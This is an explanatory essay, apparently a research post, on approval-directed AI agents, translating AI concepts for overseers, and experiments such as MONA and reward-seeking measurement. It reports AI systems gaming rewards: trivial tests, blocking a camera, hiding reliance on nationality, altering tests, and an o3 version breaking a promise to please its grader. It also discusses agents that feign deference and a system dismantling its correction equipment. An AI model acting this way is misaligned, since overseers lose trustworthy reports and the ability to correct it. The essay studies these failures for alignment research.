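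The commenters were less pessimistic. One said that learning about atoms had never made apples harder to eat. Another argued that our values already apply to the physical world, because the world produces a person's everyday model and that model produces his judgements. Together, the two steps give judgements about the world, whatever it is made of. This resembles approval-direction, which shows Hugh the facts and records what he says. It works as long as the facts give him a definite picture, which the million voters may not do. A third commenter thought the problem was too many possible translations, since many different goals would have the robot collecting coins in its old house and would diverge only elsewhere. That seems the better diagnosis, and it makes the choice among translations depend on somebody's values. *Ontological Crises* (2018) cautions that the standard examples usually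 describe crises whose proper resolution is fairly obvious to people.

With an approval-directed agent, informing Hugh could cause the crisis. Suppose he learns what Arthur knows, decides that nothing matters and rates every action at 0.5. Arthur still takes the action with the highest predicted rating, so tiny prediction errors will determine its choice, and a terrible action is as likely to be chosen as any other. The designers could tell Arthur to do nothing when the ratings are almost equal, if doing nothing is safe.

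Such a crisis may also pass. A commenter on Wei Dai's post described being depressed for about two weeks after losing the belief that the universe has meaning. The commenter then came to see caring as a result of how humans are built, and reported loving life. An overseer consulted during those two weeks would have poorly represented the same person's views a month later.

### A few hours at a desk

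Christiano raised a related worry in his original essay. If he thought about a question for a very long time, he might give a surprising answer, because thinking harder, or finding himself inside a thought experiment, could change his priorities. He might come to care less about the real world or become convinced that he was living in a simulation. He thought this problem was especially severe for his 2012 formalisation, which involved an outlandish process of reflection, and much less severe for approval.

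His remedy was to keep the reflection short. Reflecting for "a few hours" is close enough to ordinary life that he wouldn't expect his values or beliefs to drift far. Short periods are also easier to predict and leave less time for wholly unexpected lines of thought. He suggested specifying a few hours of sitting at his desk under completely normal conditions. More exotic overseers could be introduced later, in small steps.

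A few hours may not be enough to inform Hugh. At 250 words a minute, he can read about 60,000 words in four hours, the length of a short book. If judging a plan requires chemistry that no chemist has worked out, somebody has to decide what goes into the book and explain it to Hugh, who has no time to check it. If he studied for ten years, he could do more of this himself, but his priorities might change. Shortening the reflection therefore helps protect Hugh's values but leaves more work for the translator.

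A commenter on the design objected that the agent also has to learn or specify what "considered it at length" means, and needs a model of the present Hugh to start the reflection from, and so doubted that approval was much more robust than other ways of learning human values. A defender replied that a model could learn to imitate the ratings people give after reflecting, just as it would learn anything else from examples. Christiano accepts part of the objection. On Arbital, he calls defining reflection a tricky philosophical problem, since it seems to involve working out what a system "really wants", or what it would do if it made no mistakes. He prefers to define an explicit process that starts from how people actually behave.

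The defender's reply works for reflection that people actually carry out. If Hugh sits at his desk for four hours before entering each sampled rating, a clock and a desk are enough to define "at length" without using the agent's ontology. A real random draw had the same advantage over an imagined consultation. But there are no examples of a person reflecting for a hundred years. Even for an imagined afternoon at the desk, Arthur has to know what "normal conditions" exclude. They presumably exclude a fire alarm, but it is harder to say whether they exclude Arthur's own briefing, since nothing like it has ever happened at that desk.

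If Hugh thinks for a fixed time, such as four hours, somebody still has to choose that time, and the choice can change his rating. Suppose he would rate the chimpanzee trial at 0.6 after an hour, 0.8 after a day and 0.3 after a month. The designers could instead let him think until his rating settles, for example until another hour changes it by less than 0.05. But a rating that falls by 0.02 an hour would pass that test and still drop from 0.8 to 0.3 in 25 hours. Asking the reflective Hugh whether he has thought for long enough doesn't help much either. If a month of thinking has changed his mind, he will probably be glad he took the month, and he might be glad even if it had misled him.

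The present Hugh could choose the length himself, before he knows where it would lead. He might choose badly, but the choice would be his. The length would hardly matter for most of Arthur's decisions. An hour and a month would produce the same verdict on a wedding invitation, for example. Christiano makes a similar point about inferring people's values from their behaviour, suggesting that preferences about how an AI should act might need much less idealising than preferences about whole possible worlds. When different lengths give different answers, as with the chimpanzees, Arthur could report the disagreement to Hugh and wait.

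## Whether a limited translation is enough

Finding Hugh, consulting him and informing him all seem to need some translation of the AI's concepts, at least when the consultation is only hypothetical. But that translation may not have to be complete or exact. Christiano has argued that small errors in it would do little harm, that it need cover only questions people can already ask, and that today's overseer can leave harder questions to a wiser successor. If he is right, approval keeps much of its advantage over a goal, because a goal needs a translation that stays accurate however hard the agent optimizes for it.

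### A bored overseer

In his original essay, Christiano imagines that Hugh feels apathetic and barely looks at the actions he rates, perhaps giving 0.7 to anything that looks routine. Arthur would then answer Hugh's letters with bland, routine replies. Hugh would soon notice, unless he had approved of actions that hid the problem. A mistake in a goal is more dangerous, because it can give the agent a reason to conceal the mistake and to stop Hugh from correcting it. This would happen if the agent's goal were Hugh's income and Hugh also cared about his family.

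Christiano expects other mistakes to be similarly mild. If Arthur is cleverer than Hugh expected, it can't use all its cleverness, because Hugh won't approve of plans whose point he can't see. If Arthur misunderstands what Hugh likes, it will probably do too little rather than something malicious. Hugh can guard against deeper misunderstandings by giving a high rating to the action of asking him.

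Picking out the wrong overseer could be worse. Suppose the designers' description of Hugh accidentally describes another intelligent being. That being would expect Hugh to fix the error if Arthur behaved oddly, so it would approve only of actions that looked reasonable to Hugh, until Hugh could no longer interfere. Christiano thinks this is unlikely, because a failed attempt to describe Hugh probably won't describe another mind as capable as his, just as random changes to a chess program rarely produce a different program that plays good chess. This argument works well for a description written in mathematics. It works less well for one that a system learns from examples, which could pick out another person as capable as Hugh, such as someone else typing at his keyboard.

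Arthur may not need to understand much about Hugh to avoid the worst actions. On Arbital, Christiano borrows an example from Yudkowsky, in which an AI considers taking the user's brain apart to learn its contents. Christiano says an AI doesn't need to be very smart to see that the user won't approve. Even a weak system could learn that Hugh tends to approve of actions that get him candy and disapprove of actions that take control away from him. Christiano pictures the possible interpretations of Hugh's preferences as a landscape, with the right one inside a huge crater of others that are good enough. He argues that designers only need to get the agent somewhere in the crater, because any agent there will ask Hugh what to do and won't manipulate him, so it will eventually end up in the right place.

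### Errors that a search can find

Yudkowsky objected that a system trained to predict people might learn that they approve of whatever maximises expected utility, but have a slightly wrong idea of what utility is. It might then kill its users because that action scored highest. Christiano replied that this would plainly be a bad prediction of what people approve of, so the only question is how hard it would be for the system to notice that the prediction is bad, or at least uncertain. He said it looks comically bad to a person, but allowed that this might be partly because we are people predicting people. A commenter suggested that an action near a good one is probably good too if both come from the range of things people ordinarily do. The same may not hold for an action picked by a search over everything an AI could do.

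Yudkowsky has since put the point more generally. Image classifiers make bizarre mistakes on some pictures that look ordinary, and he expects any function learned from human labels to have similar flaws, which he calls "weird squiggles". He doesn't think any realistic amount of extra computing power would remove them. These flaws matter when the search is powerful, because a plan that achieves something difficult is already strange compared with a random plan. The number of evaluations matters too. *Act based approval directed agents for IDA skeptics* estimates that useful AI labour would require people to evaluate billions or trillions of plans, so a learned substitute has to replace Hugh. Over that many plans, even very rare errors will turn up, as they did when Arthur searched through millions of descriptions.

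Christiano proposes training on the strange plans as they turn up. When the search finds a plan that the learned Hugh overrates, the real Hugh corrects the rating, the designers retrain the model, and the search moves on to something else. He expects this to limit the total number of errors. This works as long as people can recover from every error, but an AI might mistakenly decide to dismantle the equipment for correcting it.

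For that case, Christiano hopes for a model that never fails catastrophically, rather than an exact copy of Hugh's judgement. This may be easier because the designers can leave a wide margin around anything catastrophic. For example, Arthur could refuse to touch the rating equipment at all, even though Hugh would have been happy for it to dust the keyboard. This approach works only if keeping the margin doesn't make Arthur's ordinary work much harder, and if training can distinguish models that keep it from models that would fail in some rare case.

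A participant in the same discussion doubted that anyone could separate out catastrophes in this way if the AI was supposed to help with something as big as preventing nuclear war, because every part of its reasoning would bear on whether a catastrophe happened. Splitting the work into thousands of small decisions wouldn't help much, because the AI might get many of them wrong in the same direction. The objection seems right for work of that kind, since an agent that negotiates between nuclear powers can't stay well away from anything irreversible the way an agent that sorts Hugh's letters can.

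Yudkowsky also doubts that the crater is easy to land in, because he thinks deference is unnatural for a capable mind. He compares it to believing that 51, which is 3 times 17, is a prime number. There is probably some way to build a superintelligence that holds this belief, acts on it even to its own detriment and never reasons its way out of it, but he doesn't expect training on human-labelled examples to find one. Christiano replied that he isn't counting on deference learned in one situation to carry over to another. He wants to train for it on all inputs, and asks how much larger the model would have to be as a result. Another participant suspected that most of the crater consists of agents that seem deferential until they can safely stop. Christiano thinks such agents were never in the crater, but he agreed that whether training can rule them out is still an open question.

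### Questions people can already ask

Even perfectly predicting Hugh's ratings wouldn't help with a plan he can't understand. In an example from *Act based approval directed agents for IDA skeptics*, an AI inventing nanotechnology considers whether to explore "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances". Hugh doesn't know what these are, so a complete translation would have to teach him.

Christiano and colleagues propose settling for narrow elicitation, in which the AI has to answer only questions that already mean something to people, and only when the answer would be unambiguous to anyone who knew what was happening. Hugh can ask whether anyone will get hurt without understanding the resonances. The AI doesn't have to explain new concepts, such as carbon-14, or decide what a word means in borderline cases, such as the moral status of chimpanzees.

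They think this may be enough for safety, because people who are doing well are clearly alive and healthy. If it becomes unclear whether Hugh is alive or healthy, something has already gone wrong, and Arthur should have chosen another plan.

The most important questions are about causes. Suppose Arthur predicts a video of Hugh eating breakfast next week. The ordinary explanation is that Hugh was safe, got up and walked past a working camera. But the same video could come from a moving picture in front of the camera, a robot built to resemble Hugh, or Hugh himself with tiny computers controlling some of his neurons. Each of these requires somebody to do extra work. A moving picture, for example, could show anything, and will show Hugh at breakfast only if somebody makes sure it does. Arthur has to tell Hugh whether the ordinary explanation is true. If it isn't, Arthur doesn't have to describe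 what happened instead, and may even attribute it to chance.

This focus on causes helps with several awkward cases. In one, an AI describes the world as constantly changing fields, and Hugh asks it whether this is the same chair he was sitting on a minute ago. The AI should say yes, although nothing in its model stayed the same, because "the same chair" is Hugh's explanation for why the chair at 7:06 looks like the chair at 7:05. If somebody had swapped the chair for a lookalike at 7:05, it would be plainly wrong to say that nothing had happened to it. If somebody had instead replaced it one tiny piece at a time during that minute, philosophers could argue about whether it was still the same chair, but it would still be wrong to say that it looked the same because nobody had touched it.

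Narrow elicitation doesn't require Hugh to decide which arrangements of atoms count as a strawberry, even when an AI could make one from scratch. If he wants an ordinary strawberry, he can ask whether it came from a strawberry plant, whether that plant grew from a seed, and where the seed came from. Eventually he gets back to a plant that was alive before the AI did anything unusual, and nobody disputes that it was a strawberry plant. With this approach, he may turn down a synthetic strawberry that he would have enjoyed.

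The method can work even when the person's theory is false. Suppose Hugh thinks flu comes from miasma, a kind of bad air, while the AI's model contains viruses. Ten people fall ill after a party. If they caught flu from one another, the AI should say that miasma was present, because something real caused the pattern that Hugh uses miasma to explain. If a terrorist used the guest list to poison all ten, Hugh would see the same pattern, but the AI shouldn't say that miasma was present. Christiano and colleagues admit that the boundaries are fuzzy, and they wouldn't treat a wrong answer about miasma as evidence that a method had failed.

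They are stricter about some cases of machines in people's brains. Alice asks Bob for a random number between 1 and 10, and he says 7. If tiny machines had nudged one of his neurons, the AI could still call the answer random, since people have no better explanation for a 7. Then Alice asks for the capital of France, and Bob says Paris. People would explain this by saying that he learned it and is answering honestly. If somebody has replaced that part of his brain with a machine that works out what to say, the AI would be clearly wrong to answer that Bob learned it in school.

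### Machines nobody can describe

Bob's 7 is harmless, but the translation $c$ leaves out anything Hugh has no concept for, which might include tiny machines that could easily overpower everybody. If Hugh asked whether people were in control, the translated answer would be yes. Christiano originally expected this to be a severe problem, but he now thinks it is probably manageable as long as people's own AI can compete with any hostile one. He reasons that events we can't understand are a problem only if they have consequences we can understand.

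For example, the machines might bias seemingly random events in people's brains so that, after years of thought, people decide to fill the world with paperclips. Hugh can describe paperclips even though he can't describe the machines. Suppose his conclusions depend on 10,000 events that he regards as coin tosses. He would expect about 5,000 of them to push him towards paperclips, with a standard deviation of 50. If the AI tells him that 5,300 do, the excess is six standard deviations, and he can conclude that the events aren't random without knowing what is biasing them.

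This works only if the AI knows which way each event pushes him. It might predict only the next few weeks, while the harm takes decades to appear. Christiano replies that an AI that is causing such harm, or could prevent it, must be reasoning abstractly about the machines' long-term effects. People need access to that reasoning, and they can follow its conclusions without a concept of the machines. If the reasoning instead takes place in computers made out of the tiny machines, the AI either has some reason to expect those computers to favour certain outcomes or is simulating them in detail. In both cases it has knowledge that people could ask for.

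The argument is fairly strong for harm that somebody plans. It doesn't cover accidents that the AI doesn't foresee, such as machines that slowly poison the soil. But a fully informed Hugh wouldn't foresee these either if he knew only what the AI knew, so a complete translation wouldn't help to prevent them.

### Leaving it to tomorrow's Hugh

Narrow questions can tell Hugh whether a plan leaves him fed and unharmed, but not whether it is good in the long run. That might depend on whether some alien form of life matters morally, and people may not yet have the concepts to decide. Christiano and colleagues suggest that Hugh should judge only the near future and choose somebody he trusts to judge the rest. In a simple world without chance events, it would work like this:

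1. The AI considers many possible actions, each of which leads to a different version of Hugh tomorrow.
2. Today's Hugh asks narrow questions about what happens to each version, and picks the one whose decisions he would trust most. Call this person $H_1$.
3. The AI predicts whom $H_1$ would pick from the same range of possible worlds. This is $H_2$.
4. The AI repeats the prediction many times, which gives $H_3$, $H_4$ and so on.
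5. The AI takes the action that it predicts the last person in the chain would like most.

Suppose the AI is deciding whether to lock Hugh's door. If it leaves the door unlocked, tomorrow's Hugh will have missed a meal, so today's Hugh prefers the version of himself behind the locked door. He doesn't try to work out what this choice will mean in a hundred years. He would usually pick a version of himself, since he trusts people like him, but he could pick somebody else if he were about to die or thought they would decide more wisely. People later in the chain have had time to learn, so they can judge matters that today's Hugh can't.

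The proposal depends on four assumptions. It must be fairly easy to keep people safe and reasonably happy while the AI acquires resources and keeps options open for them. People must be willing to let the AI look after the basics and otherwise wait until they decide what they want. The AI must be able to reason about what people want and what they will say. Finally, the people in the chain must be basically reasonable.

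The AI doesn't have to predict in detail what people will think in the distant future. It can infer that they will be unhappy if they have lost all their power, and so keep some for them. Christiano and colleagues compare this with a hostile AI that gathers resources for future copies of itself, which will gather more for later copies. If a hostile AI can reason about a chain like that, an equally capable friendly one should be able to reason about a chain of people. The friendly AI must also understand what people mean by being safe and how they want to change.

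Small errors could build up. If each handover had a one in a thousand chance of going permanently wrong, a chain with one handover a day would have only a $0.999^{3650}$, or about 2.6%, chance of lasting ten years. Christiano and colleagues consider this kind of risk essentially inevitable, because people without AI also make choices every day that affect who they will be tomorrow. But those people don't search through thousands of possible future selves for the one who looks most trustworthy. Such a search may select a version of Hugh because of a flaw that today's Hugh failed to notice. The proposal allows for this by letting Hugh choose a probability distribution over people instead of one person.

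If the people who live in a future also judge it, an AI could deliberately manipulate their judgement. It might be much easier for the AI to manipulate Hugh's successors into being delighted with whatever they have than to make money for them in a competitive economy. Christiano and colleagues therefore want people in one possible future to judge a different one, by asking today's AI what would happen there. Manipulating the people in the judged future then can't improve that future's score. Christiano used the same idea against brainwashing when he proposed that Hugh rate an action as if it weren't going to happen. However, a judge from a different future may want different things from the people whose future he is judging.

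### Questions that begin with "if"

Each link in the chain depends on what somebody would say in circumstances that may never arise. The AI might have to predict how Hugh would answer a question next week if it locks the door today and takes some other action on Thursday. Under counterfactual oversight, a random draw occasionally led somebody to consult Hugh, which gave "if somebody consulted Hugh" a physical meaning. A random draw can't do this for the chain, because only one sequence of actions will happen, and nobody can check the AI's predictions about what Hugh would have said after the others.

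Christiano and colleagues aren't sure that it is reasonable to ask an AI such questions. They find it plausible only because any agent that plans far ahead has to consider these possibilities anyway, at least implicitly. This is easiest when the AI lists its own possible actions and predicts what follows from each, and much harder when it has to consider what a rival, or a future copy of itself, might have done instead. They think it fairly plausible that this will remain an open problem even if somebody solves narrow elicitation. So even if a limited translation is enough to get the information, the designers may be left with a larger problem in defining the consultation.

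### The ten-second advertisement

Tomorrow's Hugh can tell that he has eaten and that nobody has shot him, but he may not be able to tell that a clever conversation today has changed what he will believe in five years. Narrow elicitation doesn't help, because it treats a plan that works for reasons Hugh can't understand just as it treats random noise. A more ambitious version would have the AI tell Hugh whether anything he wouldn't approve of had influenced him. Christiano and colleagues doubt that the methods in their report could achieve this.

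They illustrate the problem with a brilliant marketer who wants more paperclips in the world. The marketer shows Hugh a carefully chosen ten-second advertisement. Five years later, Hugh concludes that paperclips are wonderful and devotes his time to making them. He can review his reasoning and find nothing wrong with it, and an AI that relies on his final opinion will help him.

Their solution uses the fact that manipulation like this is rare unless somebody arranges it. Before Hugh saw the advertisement, he had no strong preference about which one he saw. Suppose he could equally well have seen any of 1,000, and that after 999 of them he would rate a world full of paperclips at 0.05, but after the marketer's he rates it at 1. The average rating is

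$$\frac{999 \times 0.05 + 1}{1000} \approx 0.051.$$

If the AI acts on this average, it won't help make the paperclips, and nobody has to discover how the advertisement worked or even that it was manipulative.

To calculate the average, the AI has to consider what the marketer might have done instead, which is the harder kind of conditional question. The AI may know only that marketers exist and choose their advertisements carefully. Christiano and colleagues hope that the abstract reasoning the AI uses to predict the marketer's influence would also let it estimate what would have happened otherwise, which they consider plausible but far from certain.

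The average can also mislead. If people stayed sane only in air much like the air they evolved in, and any other mixture slowly drove them mad, then most of the Hughs in an average over many possible atmospheres would be mad. The AI would treat their opinions as the normal result of reflection. Christiano and colleagues would let the AI set the average aside when one situation most resembles the conditions people are adapted to, but they wouldn't let it favour whatever would have happened by default, since the default may include the marketer. Good influences can be rare too. If only one book in a thousand would have talked Hugh out of a cruel belief, an AI relying on the average would treat his change of mind as an aberration, unless he could say beforehand that he would rather become the person who had read it.

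### Where the values come from

Narrow elicitation is supposed to start from plain facts. *Implications of automated ontology identification*, a response to the Alignment Research Center's request for feedback, examines how far a translation learned from facts alone could go. It considers a method for training a reporter on a limited set of yes-or-no questions that people can answer perfectly, such as whether the diamond is in the vault when the vault has used only one of its mechanisms. The method guarantees that the reporter never answers yes when the truth is no, although it may answer no when the truth is yes. It also guarantees that the reporter answers yes in at least one case outside its training set.

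Together, the guarantees allow the designers to repeat the process:

1. They train a reporter on the cases that people can answer.
2. They find a new case in which the reporter answers yes. The first guarantee means that this answer must be correct.
3. They add the new case to the training set.
4. They train another reporter on the larger set, along with a new predictor if necessary, and start again.

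If they can always find a predictor that computes something useful for the next step, the process can continue until it answers every case correctly. The post doesn't prove that the process would get that far, and finds no formal contradiction in the idea. But it argues that the result is unreasonable, because people use their values to decide how a concept applies to something new. In its example, the organisers of a paragliding event distinguished between licensed and unlicensed pilots. Then a very experienced pilot arrived from another country without a local licence. The organisers had several sensible ways to classify this pilot, and they chose one according to what they wanted the distinction for. A reporter that extended human concepts correctly to every case would have to make such choices as people would. But its training data contained only facts, so it is unclear where it would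 have got the information about people's values.

The simplest reply in the comments is that the reporter doesn't have to make these choices. One commenter pointed out that it could answer "ambiguous" when somebody takes the diamond apart molecule by molecule and reassembles it. A planner that looks for a clear yes will then choose another way to keep the diamond safe. Another commenter thought the argument had changed its subject from cases with an unambiguous answer to cases where the meaning of the question depends on people's values. If the unclear cases were included from the start, nobody should have believed that a method could always handle one more case.

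The post's answer is that a reporter needs to understand values even to know when to stop. For example, a surgical robot might turn a pet dog into its own mirror image, down to the molecules. The dog would seem healthy, but it would starve because it couldn't digest any food on Earth. Mirroring the diamond would make no difference to anyone. To treat only the dog as a doubtful case, the reporter has to know what people want from dogs and from diamonds. The commenter who received this answer still thought that some extensions of the training examples, such as their logical consequences, definitely don't go too far, and that a reporter could stop there.

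The training examples might also contain more information than they seem to. One of the post's authors considered whether they already settle every case, so that repeating the process would only draw out in stages what they already contain. The author thought this unreasonable because extending a concept to new cases depends on people's values. One commenter noted that training might produce the right translation by default, much as neural networks often generalise well in practice. But the commenter saw no comparable evidence about translation, and thought it would be very scary to rely on this without better arguments.

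The clearest version of the argument needs no repetition. A commenter proposed constructing two settings that match on every training example but have different correct answers for some new case. A reporter that must never wrongly say yes has to say no to that case in both settings. For instance, two people might agree about the health of every dog in the training set, although one wants a companion and the other wants a model for an anatomy class. Only the second would be satisfied with the mirror-image dog, and the training examples don't show which person is asking.

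This argument doesn't rule out a limited translation that is allowed to refuse. The information about values then comes from Hugh and his successors, who decide what to ask and whom to trust. If there were too many refusals, Hugh would miss some good plans, but he wouldn't be fooled. He could also avoid the question of what "healthy" means by asking whether the dog will be able to eat, which has a plain answer. But he would only think to ask this if he suspected that something was wrong with a dog that looked perfectly well.

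## How approval targets behave in trained models

Researchers have started to test the parts of the target separately, on small agents and language models. They could score most of these experiments only because somebody already knew the right answer, so the results are limited evidence about an AI that knows things its overseer can't check.

### Training on approval

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and learns to take the well-rewarded ones more often. Designers could train Arthur with Hugh's ratings as the rewards, but if an action corrupts the ratings, Arthur may learn to repeat it. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, studied a remedy in which the agent takes one action and asks for a rating of another, which it draws separately. If Arthur flatters Hugh, for example, Arthur may then ask Hugh to rate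 a plain report, which gets the inflated rating. Over many rounds, every action gets the same share of the inflation, so flattery gains no advantage from it.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval" (MONA), which limits how far ahead an agent is trained to optimize. The paper cites Christiano's approval-directed agents as a similar idea. MONA is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward that its designers wouldn't want to give, by taking several steps that work only in combination.

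Let $s_i$ be the situation at step $i$ and $a_i$ the action. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action that maximises

$$r(s_i, a_i) + \mathbb{E}[\text{rewards at all later steps}].$$

MONA favours the action that maximises

$$r^I(s_i, a_i) + r^A(s_i, a_i),$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's prospects. What happens at later steps never counts towards the earlier action. If Arthur books a train for Hugh, it gets credit when Hugh thinks the booking will be useful, and it gets no further credit if the journey goes well. Arthur can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that Hugh can see the point of.

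Farquhar and colleagues use a diagram of what influences what to prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later situations or rewards. It still has an incentive to control the approval it gets now, for instance by making a human rater believe that an action will turn out well. So the training rule does not prevent descriptions that fool Hugh in a single step.

### What the approvers had to understand

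Researchers tested the method in three environments. In the first, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash reads a programming problem, writes ten tests for it, and then writes code that is rewarded for passing those tests. The approver is an unmodified copy of the same model. It has to understand the problem well enough to judge whether each test is valid and correct, but it doesn't judge whether the tests cover the whole problem. Under ordinary training, the agent learned to write one trivial test ten times. When the problem was to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already in order, then submitted code that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent received the same kinds of reward and wrote a program that sorted the list. It scored lower than the ordinary agent on its own tests but higher on good tests that the researchers had held back.

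In the second environment, the agent summarises a loan application and then accepts or rejects it after seeing only the summary. The researchers wanted it to ignore the applicant's nationality, but they built the data so that nationality predicted the rewarded decision every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With a reward of 1 for a match and −1 for a miss, the best average score without using nationality is

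$$0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times (-1) = 0.4.$$

The approver, again a copy of the same model, only had to notice references to nationality in the summary. The ordinary agent scored above 0.4, although the approver found almost nothing to penalise. When the researchers changed only an applicant's nationality, the agent's performance fell sharply, so nationality was affecting its decisions. The MONA agent scored about as well as is possible without using nationality, and the same change made little difference to its performance.

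This is the most encouraging of the three results, because MONA worked even though the approver never detected the problem. The agent got no reward for the success of the decision that followed its summary, so it had no reason to hide anything in the summary. The approver probably contributed little. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of its penalty, and the ordinary agent behaved much as before.

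The third environment is a four-by-four board where the agent has to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it sees a box go in, so an agent that first blocks the camera can push in two boxes and score twice. The approver needed complete knowledge of the intended task, and the researchers calculated its ratings from a policy that already did the task as intended. When they added random errors to the ratings, an agent could still do well if it planned a few steps for itself, but it went back to blocking the camera if it planned too far ahead. MONA also trained an agent that always cheated at first to stop cheating.

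Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, confirmed the contrast using the original team's released data. The ordinary agent cheated 91.5% of the time, while the MONA agent never cheated and did the task as intended 99.9% of the time. Heath then replaced the exact approver with one that had learned from examples, much as a real design would replace Hugh with a learned model of him. The best of these agents never cheated either, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained these agents for at most 3,072 steps, against about a million in the original work, so they may have had too little training. We can't tell from these results whether a learned approver would stay safe once the agent became good at the task.

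### The cost of staying within the overseer's understanding

MONA agents will generally earn less reward than ordinary ones. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Top players first thought it was a blunder and later recognised it as brilliant. A human approver would probably have rated it poorly, so a MONA agent would have had trouble learning to play it. Christiano's Arthur has the same limitation in chess.

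An agent trained on approval can still outperform its approver. Suppose the approver rates each action by how well an expert would do if the expert took over afterwards. Farquhar and colleagues prove that, if training finds the best policy, the agent does at least as well as the expert from every situation. It can do better because it picks the best available next step, which the expert may not. They didn't recommend the method for the systems of early 2025, whose misbehaviour people could usually detect and correct, but they expect it to matter more when people can't.

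MONA deals with Arthur's extra knowledge by giving Arthur no reward for plans whose merits Hugh can't see, rather than by informing Hugh. If a plan depends on chemistry that no chemist has worked out, Hugh won't approve it and Arthur won't learn to propose it. The designers then have much less to translate, but they also give up the plans that most needed translating.

One compromise is to inform the approver by showing it how things turn out. Farquhar and colleagues tried this with the loan applications. They gave each summary to an unmodified model, let that model make the decision, and used its score as the approval for the summary. The agent learned to influence the unmodified model, and nationality began to affect the decisions again.

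They therefore rank kinds of approval by how much each depends on outcomes. In the safest kind, the overseer imagines finishing the task himself and asks whether the action would help. In a somewhat less restrictive kind, he predicts how useful the action will be if the agent finishes the task. If he leaves that prediction to a more powerful forecaster, such as a prediction market, he may approve an action without learning why it will succeed. For example, traders might notice that a summary gives away the applicant's nationality and correctly forecast that it will score well.

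I think the experiments' most useful lesson for informed approval is that true, relevant information can make an overseer's approval worse. Giving the overseer the traders' forecast had this effect. He needed to know how the summary would succeed. Similarly, in the vault, it wouldn't help Hugh to hear that a plan is certain to produce a video of a diamond.

None of the three environments had an agent that knew more than its approver could follow. In the two with language models, the approver was the agent's starting model, and in the board environment, the approver had the right answers from the beginning. A more knowledgeable Arthur could exploit Hugh's ignorance within one step, for example by recommending a chemical whose harmful effects only Arthur understands. Farquhar and colleagues recommend making steps small enough to evaluate accurately, but a small step can still be hard to judge.

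### Whether a model learns the developer or the grader

In reinforcement learning today, the ratings often come from a grader, an automated process that scores the model's outputs. Developers hope the model will learn to do what they intend, but it could instead learn to do whatever it thinks the grader will reward. Both lead to identical behaviour whenever the grader rewards what the developers intended, which is nearly always the case in a well-designed training run. More data of the same kind can't show which one the model has learned, just as Hugh's own ratings couldn't show whether Arthur had learned Hugh's opinion or the contents of a file.

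Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separate them by changing what a model believes about the grader. Their method has four steps:

1. They describe a fictional world in which the grader prefers one style of programming and another authority, such as the users, prefers the opposite. For instance, the grader likes single quotation marks and the users like double ones.
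2. A language model expands the description into about 4,600 documents for each authority, such as blog posts, memos and academic papers. The documents describe only what each authority wants, so the model can't learn how to behave by copying an AI in the documents.
3. They train one copy of the model on these documents and another copy on documents with the preferences swapped.
4. They give both copies the same programming tasks and compare their style.

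Write $R(G_f, D_{\neg f})$ for how often a copy uses style $f$ when it has learned that the grader $G$ wants $f$ and the other authority $D$ wants the alternative. The measure is

$$R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f).$$

This measure is positive if the model sides with the grader, negative if it sides with the other authority, and zero if it ignores both. The two authorities need opposing preferences because in preliminary trials, where the documents described only one authority, models tended to assume that the others had the same preferences. A model that aimed only to please users might therefore have followed the grader's taste. The researchers left the preferences out of the prompt because, when they included them, GPT-5.5 treated the conflict as a test and wrote its code in the users' style.

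To check the measure, the researchers trained three models, each to please a known authority, and it mostly identified the right one. The model trained to please users, however, leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks. The researchers attribute this to the model's training, not to the measure, which is plausible because the starting model already leaned towards the grader.

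They then applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in one run of reinforcement learning that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of programming tasks, later versions sided more with the grader when it conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. The balance between those three changed comparatively little when the grader wasn't involved, so the model had not merely become more responsive to authority in general.

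A second experiment moved from quotation marks, which are harmless, to honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain editing tool, but it could finish its task only by breaking the promise. One copy of the model learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other learned the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise: grader wants the task finished, leadership wants honesty | Broke the promise: grader wants honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Difference |
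|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The difference also grew on a task that tempted the model to falsify a report. The late version behaved much like an approval-directed agent whose overseer was the grader. It sometimes recognized what the leadership wanted. In one transcript, the model recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure, reasoned that the grader would run tests, and decided to break its promise.

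Training that rewards cheating seems to strengthen a model's tendency to favour the grader. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two models on programming tasks where they learned to alter the tests instead of solving the problem. Højmark and colleagues measured how far each model favoured the grader on short programming tasks. After this training, the average difference had risen from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

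All the evidence of a rise during ordinary training comes from a single run, which did not include safety training. The method also depends on a small translation, because what the documents mean by "grader" has to match a concept inside the model. Højmark and colleagues expect a match, since it is useful for any capable model to represent who is talking to it, what scores it and who trains it. But they acknowledge that far more reinforcement learning could change these concepts into ones that ordinary documents don't describe well.

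The experiment also can't distinguish informed from uninformed approval. Anybody can see which quotation marks a program uses or whether the model broke its promise, so a model that sided with its developers every time might still be acting on what they would say in ignorance. To test this, researchers would need cases where the model knows something that would change the developers' minds, and the researchers would have to know it too to score the result.

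### Putting the target in writing

Developers can also tell a model in writing whose wishes count, as OpenAI does in its Model Spec. Højmark and colleagues didn't measure this document's influence, but say it might be stronger than the grader's. When they first tried to train gpt-oss-120b to favour particular authorities, it often went back to ranking OpenAI's policies above users' requests, which suggests that such rules matter.

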